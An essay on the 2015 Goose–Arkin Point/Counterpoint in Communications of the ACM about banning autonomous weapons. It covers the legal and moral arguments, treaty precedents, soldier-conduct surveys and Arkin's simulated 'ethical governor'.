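# Goose and Arkin on Banning Killer Robots: The 2015 Debate in Communications of the ACM

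## The 2015 exchange and the terms it used

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. In December 2015, *Communications of the ACM* printed two short articles on whether states should ban such weapons by treaty. *Communications* is the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. It ran the articles as a "Point/Counterpoint" under a shared title, "The Case for Banning Killer Robots". Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, wrote the Point. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote the Counterpoint.

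Goose argues in his article that autonomous weapons would let machines make life-and-death decisions, might never be able to comply with the law of war, and would spread quickly once any country had them. He wants states to ban their development, production and use before they enter service, and to require human control over every decision to kill. Human Rights Watch (2015) also posted the article on its site on 24 November.

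Arkin (2015) argues in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots: Counterpoint* that soldiers already kill civilians through crime, carelessness and error, and that robots on narrowly defined missions may one day kill fewer. He wants a moratorium and a research program until we know whether this is true, and he considers a ban before then premature.

Moshe Vardi, the magazine's editor-in-chief, introduced the pair with an editorial, *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that sided with neither. He found Goose's moral line too vague to apply to modern battle, and he doubted that military designers would ever give protecting civilians the priority Arkin hoped for. He still welcomed the exchange because, to the best of his knowledge, computing researchers had never before publicly grappled with such an important issue. That claim is somewhat overstated, since computer scientists argued openly in the 1980s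 over whether anyone could write trustworthy software for President Reagan's planned missile shield.

### The two authors

Goose worked on disarmament before he took up autonomous weapons. He joined Human Rights Watch in 1993, and its biographical page, *Stephen Goose*, says he was instrumental in bringing about the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers, the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines and the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions. He and Human Rights Watch co-founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which received the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. In 2013 they co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on the same model, as a coalition of private groups pressing governments for a treaty on a single type of weapon.

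Arkin had spent most of a decade trying to build the technology he was defending. His Georgia Tech faculty page, *Ronald Arkin*, lists him as director of the Mobile Robot Laboratory and author of *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), and says he has given expert testimony to the United Nations, the Red Cross and the Pentagon. The book grew out of a three-year project for the U.S. Army Research Office. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), his final report on the project, describes the design of an artificial "conscience" for a robot, software that would limit its lethal actions to those permitted by the law of war and the rules of engagement.

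The same project included an online opinion survey. About 56 percent of respondents objected to an autonomous robot taking human life in open warfare and covert operations. The typical respondent was a young, educated man with a positive attitude toward robots, so the survey is weak evidence of wider public opinion, but it suggests that some people who liked robots were also uneasy about these weapons.

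The military funded much of this work, and Arkin disclosed this openly. His slides for a defense industry audience, *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014), open with a list of his past and current military funders. They then list what armies wanted from robots at the time: fewer soldiers, a larger battlefield, longer reach and fewer casualties on their own side. Arkin noted that reducing ethical violations was not yet among these motives.

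### How the issue reached a computing magazine

Human Rights Watch published its first report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in November 2012. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator, it made the same demand in *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Governments moved unusually quickly for disarmament diplomacy. In November 2013, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to hold talks on the subject. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state could have blocked the talks.

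The first meeting took place in Geneva on 13–16 May 2014. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's own record of the week, Wareham (2014) counted 87 participating nations, five of which called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. No country said openly that it was developing autonomous weapons. Arkin debated the British roboticist Noel Sharkey before the delegates. He called a ban premature and backed a moratorium, the position he defended in print eighteen months later.

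Representatives of 90 countries attended a second meeting on 13–17 April 2015, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015). Goose thought it the richest discussion of the subject so far and reported that only the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring the weapons. *Postgame* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a less enthusiastic account. It describes the discussion as more focused than the year before, but with states still holding "widely divergent views" of what an autonomous weapon is. The talks have continued since.

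In January 2015, between the two Geneva meetings, Goose spoke to AI researchers in Austin, Texas, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). His speech, *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, asked the association to issue a statement opposing the development of autonomous weapons. Arkin argued against him at the conference. The official report by Morris, Koenig and colleagues (2015), *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a debate on autonomous weapons and prints a photograph of the two men on either side of the moderator, Thomas Dietterich. The December articles were therefore their second exchange, and Goose's article reuses much of his Austin speech, often word for word.

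An open letter brought the quarrel into *Communications*. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced it on 28 July 2015 at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires, and its signers included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The letter, as reproduced by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), says autonomous weapons will be feasible "within years, not decades". It predicts that if any major military power pushes ahead, an arms race will follow and the weapons will become as cheap and common as the Kalashnikov rifle. It calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Goose cites the letter in support of his treaty, but its demand is narrower than his because it covers only "offensive" weapons.

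In the December issue, Goose wrote that more than 1,000 AI professionals, roboticists and others had signed the letter, while Vardi wrote of over 20,000 signatories. The list stayed open after the launch and included both researchers and other endorsers. Goose's figure fits the number of researchers who had signed at about the time of release. On 29 July, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, already counted over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 other people. The campaign's later copy lists 20,171 names, which matches Vardi's total. Of these, 2,981 were AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 were other endorsers. The count on the Future of Life Institute's host page, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), has since reached 34,378. The useful 2015 figure for opinion in the field is the number of researchers, about 3,000 or 15 percent of Vardi's total.

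### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, pointed out in 2013 that both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch endorsed the definition at the head of this section. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) also set out the vocabulary that both sides went on using. A human is "in the loop" when a person decides to attack, "on the loop" when a person supervises the machine and can override it, and "out of the loop" when nobody does either.

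Three examples show why it is hard to define an autonomous weapon. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, however far away its operator is, because the operator chooses the target and fires. The Phalanx, a gun mounted on naval ships, fires at incoming missiles by itself when in automatic mode. The open letter describes a small armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them.

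Everyone in the debate would call the quadcopter an autonomous weapon. The ship's gun is harder to classify, because it also selects and attacks targets under the definition's literal wording. The British government, in a statement quoted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, stressed that a human operator oversees the whole engagement. One of the letter's organizers, writing in The Conversation in August 2015, excluded the Phalanx because it is defensive and the letter was about offensive weapons. Goose told his Austin audience that the campaign was concerned with future systems, not those in use. Arkin's slides, by contrast, list the Phalanx, the Patriot missile and the cruise missile as lethal autonomy that armies had already deployed.

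Human supervision gives less control than it seems to. Heyns warned that a robot may decide in nanoseconds, using information its supervisor cannot practically see, and that the supervisor then has no real power to override it. The doubtful cases also went beyond missile defense. The organizer writing in The Conversation pointed to a Samsung sentry robot on the border between the two Koreas that had an automatic mode for killing people. If that description was right, a treaty signed in 2015 would have come too late to be wholly preemptive.

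Vardi thought the concept of autonomy was flawed. In the film *The Terminator*, a distant computer network chooses the robot assassin's victim, so strictly speaking the robot is not autonomous. In Austin, Goose had conceded that there were no agreed definitions of the weapons or of human control over them, but argued that treaty negotiators always settle definitions last. He left both points out of the December article. Arkin saw the missing definitions as a reason to wait, and he wanted a moratorium to last at least until people agreed on what they were regulating.

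### The legal tests

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in war. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military targets apart from civilians and civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Goose paraphrases proportionality as forbidding attacks in which the harm "outweighs" the gain. The U.S. Army wording on Arkin's slides uses "excessive", which gives commanders more latitude. Under either wording, someone must weigh lives against military advantage, and Goose doubts that a machine could do this because a slight change in the facts can change the answer.

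The Martens Clause is a treaty provision that holds conduct in war to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Goose thinks autonomous weapons would probably meet neither standard. In his slides, Arkin quotes the objection that lawyers have no accepted interpretation of the clause, and adds that it is unclear how anyone would measure the public conscience, or even who the public is.

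Meaningful human control is the standard that people must keep real control over decisions to use force, though its details were never settled. Most of the states that spoke in Geneva in May 2014 supported it, but the United States preferred "appropriate" levels of human judgment. Goose and Arkin both endorse the phrase, which is broad enough to cover their different positions. At the campaign's launch, Goose demanded in a statement from Human Rights Watch (2013) that a person always be "in-the-loop" for battlefield decisions. Arkin would meet the standard by letting people override the weapon while it is running, which in Heyns's terms puts them on the loop.

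### A ban, a moratorium or limits on use

A preemptive ban is a treaty with no end date that forbids the development, production and use of a weapon before it enters service. Goose's version would not affect most robotics. It would cover research only if the technology can be used solely for autonomous weapons, or if the researchers explicitly intend it for them.

A moratorium is a halt that governments can lift once stated conditions are met. According to the UN News article *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, Heyns asked each state to suspend the production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons, among other activities, until there was an international framework for them. Arkin's moratorium covers development and deployment. Besides agreed definitions, he wants to know whether the technology can spare civilians. He also wants research to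 continue in the meantime, but he does not say in his article where research stops and development begins.

Rules limiting use would keep the weapons legal but confine them to certain missions or places. Arkin suggests allowing them for clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarized zone, but not for counterinsurgency, where more civilians would be present. Goose rejects this approach, arguing that armies that own a weapon will be tempted, in the heat of battle, to use it where the rules forbid it.

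Arkin holds more than one of these positions. He supports a moratorium now and limited use later, and he writes that he is "not averse to a ban" if the goal of reducing civilian deaths proves unachievable. Goose names no finding that would lead him to stop supporting the treaty.

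## Goose's case for a treaty before the weapons exist

In Communications of the ACM, Goose lists his reasons for a ban without ranking them and asks readers to take them together. Progress in AI would weaken some of these reasons, leave others unchanged and strengthen the rest. Goose wants a treaty with no end date, and reasons that stop applying as the technology improves cannot justify one.

### Doubts that engineers might settle

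Goose doubts that machines could ever follow the law of war. To tell a civilian from a fighter who wears no uniform, an attacker often has to judge what the person intends to do. In 2014 Goose published a longer version of his case, *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, in the German journal Ethik und Militär. There he argues that soldiers can read intentions largely because they relate to other people as fellow humans. A machine that could not read intentions would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

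Goose thinks proportionality would be even harder. Human Rights Watch explained why in *Making the Case* (2016), its reply to critics of a ban. The usual legal test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack under the conditions at the moment of the strike. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon in advance has to rely on its makers' predictions of how it will react to situations they didn't foresee.

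These are forecasts, and Goose admits that nobody can predict what technology might produce many years from now. Engineers can measure how often a system mistakes civilians for fighters, so the doubt about distinction can be tested. Proportionality is harder to test because commanders disagree about the right answer. But if a machine's choices in realistic trials matched those of good commanders, the remaining objection would be the moral one that a machine should not make such choices at all.

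Goose also worries that when machines fight each other, the complex algorithms on each side would interact in ways nobody had planned. His 2014 article repeats a Pentagon directive's list of possible failures, including coding errors, jamming, decoys and cyberattacks. Better engineering would help with many of these, but less with interactions between opposing algorithms, since enemies are unlikely to test their secret software against each other before a war.

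### The moral line

In Austin, Goose called the moral objection "perhaps the most powerful", though he conceded that not everyone shares it. He said many people feel it is simply wrong to let machines decide who lives and who dies. He supported this view by appealing to compassion, dignity and public revulsion.

He describes compassion as a key check on killing. *Making the Case* cites the work of a retired U.S. Army Ranger, who found that many soldiers resist killing so strongly that they will die before they overcome it. Human Rights Watch infers that soldiers must be even more reluctant to kill civilians. That is plausible, but it is based on how soldiers treat enemy fighters, and the long record of soldiers killing civilians counts against it. The argument is also about results. If compassion matters because it saves lives, a machine that spared more people would answer the objection.

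The argument from dignity does not depend on results, so it would apply even to autonomous weapons that never made an error. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch argues that a killing respects human dignity only if whoever decides on it understands the value of a life and what its loss means. An autonomous weapon would instead reduce its target to data points.

A gunner who shells a map reference does not consider his victims as individuals either. Human Rights Watch can reply that a person still made the decision and has to live with it. The reply is consistent, but it protects something that is rather abstract to the victim, and anyone who accepts it must be willing to keep the decision human even if more people die. Bonnie Docherty, the lead author of the 2025 report, came close to saying so in a press release, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).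 She acknowledged that soldiers and police often commit terrible abuses, "but it would be worse to replace them with machines", because people are at least able to respect rights and understand the consequences of their actions. That is her reason for wanting humans in charge, but it does not settle how many extra deaths would be too many.

Goose's appeal to public revulsion rests on the Martens Clause. Some lawyers reply that the clause only fills gaps in the law, and that such gaps are rare. Human Rights Watch answers that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a gap exists. As evidence of the public conscience, it cites a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, in which 56 percent opposed the weapons, and a 2013 American survey, in which 68 percent of those with a view opposed them. The figure was 73 percent among active-duty troops. A 56 percent majority is weak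 evidence of the public conscience, and only 34 percent of respondents in the international survey gave the reason that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

### Nobody to punish

Goose says it could be difficult to hold anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, whether the operator, superior officer, programmer or manufacturer. *Making the Case* argues that the machine has no criminal intent and cannot suffer punishment, and that its commander did not order the particular attack. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts can convict superiors who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. But a machine commits no crime in the legal sense, and its commander may have had no way to foresee or stop what it did. In the United States, victims who sue would also face the immunity that protects the government and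 many of its contractors.

Critics reply that whoever deploys a weapon is responsible for it, and that states should not give up a reduction in battlefield harm just to always have a human to blame. The second argument is partly persuasive, but it assumes that the weapons would reduce harm. Much of the problem also comes from unpredictability. If engineers could build weapons whose behavior commanders could foresee, courts could more fairly hold commanders to account. But Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2025 that AI has moved toward "black box" systems whose decisions operators cannot trace. Legislators could also create a no-fault scheme to compensate victims, but Human Rights Watch objects that money alone neither assigns blame nor deters anyone.

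### Dangers that grow as the weapons improve

Goose argues that if one country acquires autonomous weapons, others may feel they have to follow to avoid falling behind. Poorer countries could capture a weapon and copy it, which he considers easier than developing one from scratch. The better the weapons are, the more pressure rivals would feel to match them.

When a dictator orders troops to fire on a crowd, they may refuse, as even hardened soldiers sometimes do. Autonomous weapons would remove this risk, and the more reliably they worked, the more useful they would be to him. Safeguards that an army builds into its own weapons would not prevent this, because a dictator or an armed group could leave them out of theirs.

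Goose also expects leaders to go to war more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk. In Austin he added that the burden of war would shift to civilians, since the fighting would still take place in or near populated areas. This argument is less specific to autonomy than the others because, as Human Rights Watch itself points out, remotely piloted drones already keep soldiers out of danger.

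These security arguments are the most durable part of his case. The doubts about legal compliance could fade within a decade or two, and the moral argument will not persuade people who judge weapons by how many civilians they kill. But someone who expects the weapons to perform very well and has no moral objection to them still has reason to fear an arms race. However, a treaty prevents an arms race only if the main rivals join it and comply with it.

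### Why he rejects limits on use

Goose thinks that once the weapons exist, "it will not be possible to put the genie back in the bottle". He also expects any permitted use to expand. *Making the Case* supports this second point with the history of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Before the treaty banning them, their defenders often argued that an army could lawfully use them against a military target in an empty desert, but armies used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

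The example is good, but limits do not always fail. In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch notes that armies have for years used weapons with some autonomy, such as missile defenses, while limiting their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate. Human Rights Watch has also moved away from Goose's all-or-nothing position. It now proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and those that target people, and would regulate the rest. Because shooting down a missile violates nobody's dignity, this proposal fits the moral argument better than a blanket ban does.

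Goose also prefers a ban to limits because a ban covers development and production, whereas the law of war governs only use. A ban also stigmatizes the weapon, which he says restrains even countries that have not joined the treaty. There is some evidence for this. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who also supports a ban, noted that the United States had stayed out of the landmine treaty but had pledged to follow most of its terms, and that other states did not start acquiring chemical weapons when Iraq and Syria used them. But stigma only works if outsiders can recognize a violation. Doctors can identify a landmine injury, but the wreckage from a strike may not show whether a person approved it.

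### The argument from uncertainty

Goose agrees with opponents of a ban that nobody has proved technology cannot solve these problems, but he replies that nobody has proved it can. He then invokes the precautionary principle, which he explained in Austin: if an action might cause harm, whoever wants to take it must show that it will not. On this view, armies must prove that autonomous weapons are safe, and states can ban them without waiting for scientific certainty.

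Taken alone, the burden-of-proof argument supports a delay rather than a permanent ban. If armies met that burden, the reason for the prohibition would be gone. Goose did recommend national moratoria in 2014, but only as a stopgap for countries that were not ready for a ban.

Goose can strengthen the argument by pointing out that states can repeal a ban they turn out not to need, but cannot recall weapons that have spread around the world. This is a reason to demand very good evidence before lifting a ban, but not a reason to ignore that evidence if it arrives. To justify a permanent ban, he needs either the moral argument or the claim that the weapons would be dangerous even if they worked perfectly.

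A ban on development would also stop armies from building and testing the systems that could provide the proof, so a precautionary ban could become permanent by default. And if autonomous weapons might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, precaution is also a reason against a ban.

### The blinding-laser precedent

Goose's best example of a preemptive ban is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed, as one of their combat functions, to blind people permanently, but it does not forbid making them. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), by the Red Cross lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck, ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. The protocol also allows incidental blinding and the use of lasers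 against optical equipment. Goose's proposal covers development and production, so it goes well beyond this precedent.

The weapons were also further along than the word "preemptive" suggests. According to Doswald-Beck, a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser in the spring of 1995 that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The U.S. Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometer away. Some governments had dismissed the subject as science fiction, but these products changed their minds and showed that the weapons would spread quickly.

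The United States was the only country to oppose the protocol outright at the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995. Its military lawyers considered deliberate blinding lawful, as Human Rights Watch reported that year. After Human Rights Watch published details of the American laser programs and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, the Pentagon changed its position on 1 September. In *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, the military analyst William Arkin (1995), who is not the roboticist, quoted a senior Pentagon official who explained the change by saying that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

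That remark is the main difficulty for Goose's argument. The Pentagon gave up a weapon it did not need, and kept its lasers for aiming and measuring distance. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) listed twelve conditions that have helped weapons bans succeed, including that the weapon is ineffective or easy to replace, that the ban is clear and narrow, and that others can identify violations. She found that only one of the twelve, pressure from civil society, clearly favored a ban on autonomous weapons. She compared autonomous weapons to crossbows and submarines, which states tried and failed to ban.

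Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this objection in *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to diplomats that same month. It acknowledged that blinding lasers are one type of weapon while autonomous weapons are a broad class that could transform war, and argued that this makes a ban more urgent. Crootof replied that the memorandum does not address how the difference affects states' willingness to give the weapons up. She is right, because the more an army stands to gain from a weapon, the more a ban is needed and the less likely the army is to accept one. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Human Rights Watch claimed more modestly that the protocol shows states can set limits on an emerging technology, which the history supports.

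### What researchers could still do

Goose also uses the laser ban to answer the fear that his treaty would stifle research. Laser technology kept developing after 1995, and surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct eyesight. His treaty would not affect self-driving cars or remotely piloted drones, since it would cover only research that has no use except in autonomous weapons or is explicitly intended to build them.

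Very little software is useful only for weapons. A program that recognizes vehicles in a video can help a rescue team or guide a missile. The treaty would therefore depend mostly on its test of intent, which would stop a defense ministry from openly ordering an autonomous weapon but not from funding all the parts separately. It would restrict most AI researchers very little, but for the same reason it would do little to slow the underlying technology.

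### Vague lines and hidden software

Vardi objected that Goose's moral line assumes people make every life-and-death decision on today's battlefield. He argued that a lethal strike results from many decisions, some made by people and some by machines, and that it is nearly impossible to say which decision caused a death.

Human Rights Watch now has a better reply than Goose gave in 2015. Its 2025 report separates autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, which suggest targets to an officer who still decides whether to strike. Human Rights Watch also admits that such software can mislead the officer, for example by relying on phone data that cannot show who is carrying the phone. The problem is no longer hypothetical, since Human Rights Watch has documented Israel's military use of automated digital tools, as it notes in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

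A person's approval is therefore not enough, and Human Rights Watch breaks meaningful control down into conditions. Operators must understand the system and be able to intervene, and there must be limits on its targets and on where and how long it operates. Defining control this way means accepting Vardi's point that it is a matter of degree. But his objection is weaker than he thought, because a vague distinction can still have clear cases on either side. Armies are bound by the standard of "excessive" civilian harm even though it is vague too.

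Wallach raised more practical obstacles. He argued that autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often using civilian parts. The difference between a lethal and a nonlethal robot may be a few lines of code, which a government could remove before an inspection and put back afterward. The features don't have to be advanced, either. He imagined a walking robot loaded with explosives and sent by GPS to an enemy outpost. While the robot is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. A rule requiring a last check before the explosion would also raise questions about cruise missiles, which armies do not intend to give up.

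Human Rights Watch's 2024 submission suggests reporting requirements and verification mechanisms, but does not explain how inspectors would find a switch hidden in software. Wallach argues that a ban is worth having even if some states cheat, because it gives everyone else grounds to condemn and punish them. He would start from the principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, require a person to authorize each strike in real time, and allow exceptions such as missile defense. Anyone who wanted a further exception would have to show that the weapon was controllable and accept responsibility for its use. This keeps Goose's burden of proof, but it also allows the kind of exceptions that Goose expected armies to abuse.

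## Arkin's case for a moratorium and more research

Arkin doubts that most soldiers can follow the law of war under the stress and pace of modern combat, so he thinks a robot that followed it better than they do, even if imperfectly, would save civilians. He hopes such a robot can be built, and argues that researchers have a moral duty to find out before a treaty stops their work.

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) calls Arkin "perhaps the most vocal and enthusiastic advocate" of developing autonomous weapons. That is a little unfair, since Arkin backs a moratorium and says in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* that he hopes nobody will ever need them. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) repeated his offer to accept a ban if such weapons could not reduce civilian deaths.

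### What American troops told the Army

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from Iraq, where a U.S. Army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between 28 August and 3 October 2006. The questionnaires were anonymous. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) describes the main purpose as assessing the troops' mental health and the care available to them. As Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, explained, the team also asked about ethics for the first time, so that the Army could improve its training. The advocacy group Human Rights First listed the main answers:

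| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
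| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, give a different last figure for soldiers, 44 percent. By either figure, close to half of the soldiers would not commit to reporting a killing.

Fewer troops, about 10 percent, said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to have hit or kicked someone. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* gave the military credit because troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them. That may be true of most troops, but not of the 10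 percent who admitted abuse.

The survey is good evidence that many troops did not accept the rules, but much weaker evidence of how often they broke the most important one. Its questions about respondents' own conduct covered insults, damaged property and blows, so the answers do not show how often soldiers kill civilians unlawfully, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* adds a study of Vietnam veterans that does cover killing. All the men in it who had been in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants, but these figures do not separate witnesses from those who took part.

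Arkin is also pessimistic about reforming soldiers, but Warner and colleagues have evidence against this view. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in Iraq led their troops through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion based on clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Among soldiers surveyed in one brigade, the share who said they had destroyed property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 percent before the training to 5.0 percent about three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 percent. The real improvement may have been smaller, because the soldiers were describing their own behavior not long after their officers had told them the right answers. Still, a fair test would compare robots with well-trained soldiers rather than with the troops of 2006.

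### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Arkin attributes this partly to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to make new information fit what they already believe.

The record supports him fairly well. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator attributed to the airliner a military identification signal that came from a plane on the ground. A sailor then checked the flight schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark and the flight was late. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the crew also believed the airliner was descending when it was climbing. In Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Pentagon sources said the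 sailors had misread their radar data.

A computer reading the altitude directly would probably not have made the last mistake, but it might have made others. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether the ship's system added to the confusion when the computer-assigned track numbers of the airliner and another aircraft were switched. Admiral Crowe, who presented the findings, said that even without the false signal the plane would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A robot programmed with the same rule would have started from the same assumption. But people aboard a second American ship, the USS Sides, correctly identified the plane as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

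The case shows that frightened people can misread good data. An alarm alerting the captain that the plane was climbing might have helped as much as a weapon that fired by itself.

### Why a robot might do better

Arkin gives six reasons, and the one that depends least on progress in AI is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether a man in a doorway is armed may shoot to stay alive, while a robot can wait or move closer, and its commander can accept losing it. Robots may also carry better sensors, including radar that works through walls, and they could combine information from many sources faster than a person can. They would feel no fear or anger, and engineers could design them without the bias that Arkin sees in the Vincennes case. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their violations, which the survey suggests other soldiers often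 would not do, and Arkin thinks its presence might deter some abuse.

Most of these advantages do not require the robot to decide when to fire. Better sensors could inform a human operator, and an unarmed robot could record and report war crimes. Remote control also keeps the operator out of danger, although Arkin points out that abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones are well documented even with a person in control. That is a fair answer, but it also suggests that fear for one's own life explains less of the problem than he implies. A machine without anger would also lack the compassion that Goose counts as a check on killing.

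### Three limits

Arkin would use autonomous weapons only for narrow missions, only in high-intensity wars between states, and only alongside soldiers. He bases the first limit on what he calls bounded morality, which means meeting moral standards only within the specific missions a system was designed for. A robot guarding a demilitarized zone closed to civilians needs far less judgment than one patrolling a market. He wants soldiers to stay on the battlefield partly so that people do not forget how horrible war is. Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres disagree that soldiers should stay, and argue that sufficiently advanced autonomous weapons should replace human fighters altogether.

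These limits make the engineering easier, but the troops in the 2006 survey were fighting an insurgency, the kind of war from which Arkin would exclude robots. In a tank battle far from any town, soldiers have fewer civilians to mistreat, so a robot has less room to improve on their conduct. Clearing rooms, one of his weaker examples, is a narrow mission, but the rooms may have families in them. Sparrow's examples are better. He thinks machines could reliably recognize military targets in anti-submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on tanks or air defenses, and might do so better than people. He does not expect this in cities or against infantry or insurgents for the foreseeable future.

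### How the ethical governor works

By 2009 Arkin's laboratory had built a prototype of the ethical governor, the part of his artificial "conscience" that can block a strike. The governor sits between the robot's control system and its weapons. Arkin borrowed the name from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits.

The governor holds prohibitions, such as the rule against attacking hospitals, and obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. The prohibitions that come from the law of war stay in memory from one mission to the next, and changing them requires two keys. The rules of engagement vary with the mission. When the control system proposes a strike, the governor goes through four steps:

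1. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The required level is fixed before the mission.
2. It checks the prohibitions. If any one of them applies, it blocks the strike.
3. It checks the obligations. If none applies, the robot holds its fire, even though nothing forbids the attack.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and buildings and compares this with the target's military necessity, on a scale from 1 to 5.

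In the last step, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would destroy the target with the least harm and break no prohibition. If the harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it withholds fire. At necessity level 1 it allows no collateral damage, at level 2 only low damage, at levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and at level 5 even high damage.

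In one published test, a drone with Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy inside an area where it may attack. A hospital is to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. An obligation requires attacking the convoy, and no prohibition forbids it. The governor begins with the bomb, which is rated 90 percent effective against a small convoy, compared with 20 percent for a Hellfire. It rejects release points that would damage the hospital or the apartments and finds one that spares both. It then allows the strike, although the people in the taxi may die. In another test, the drone finds enemy troops at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

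The outcome for the taxi depends on the necessity level the designers had given targets in the area, which was 2. At level 1, the governor would have had to spare the passengers or hold its fire. People, rather than the software, had judged whether a small convoy was worth those lives by setting the necessity level and filling in the table of acceptable damage beforehand.

All of this took place in a computer simulation with made-up blast radii and damage limits. The designers also assumed that a robot could identify targets accurately and estimate how certain each identification was, the problem that worries critics most. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin called the work "baby-steps" and did not claim that it was ready for use.

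### Can anyone write the law as code?

Sparrow argued that the hardest problems are understanding a situation well enough to apply the rules and making moral judgments that rules can't settle. In many places men carry guns as a matter of honor, so a gun does not make someone a fighter. An unconscious soldier is no longer a lawful target, but he may look just like one lying in ambush. The number of civilian deaths an attack can justify depends on what destroying the target would achieve, what other means exist and how the enemy will respond. Sparrow thought a computer would need human-level intelligence to weigh all this. He also rejected the idea that ethics is a set of clear rules with a fixed order of priority. He doubted that a robot could ask for help at the right moments, since recognizing a hard moral case also takes moral judgment.

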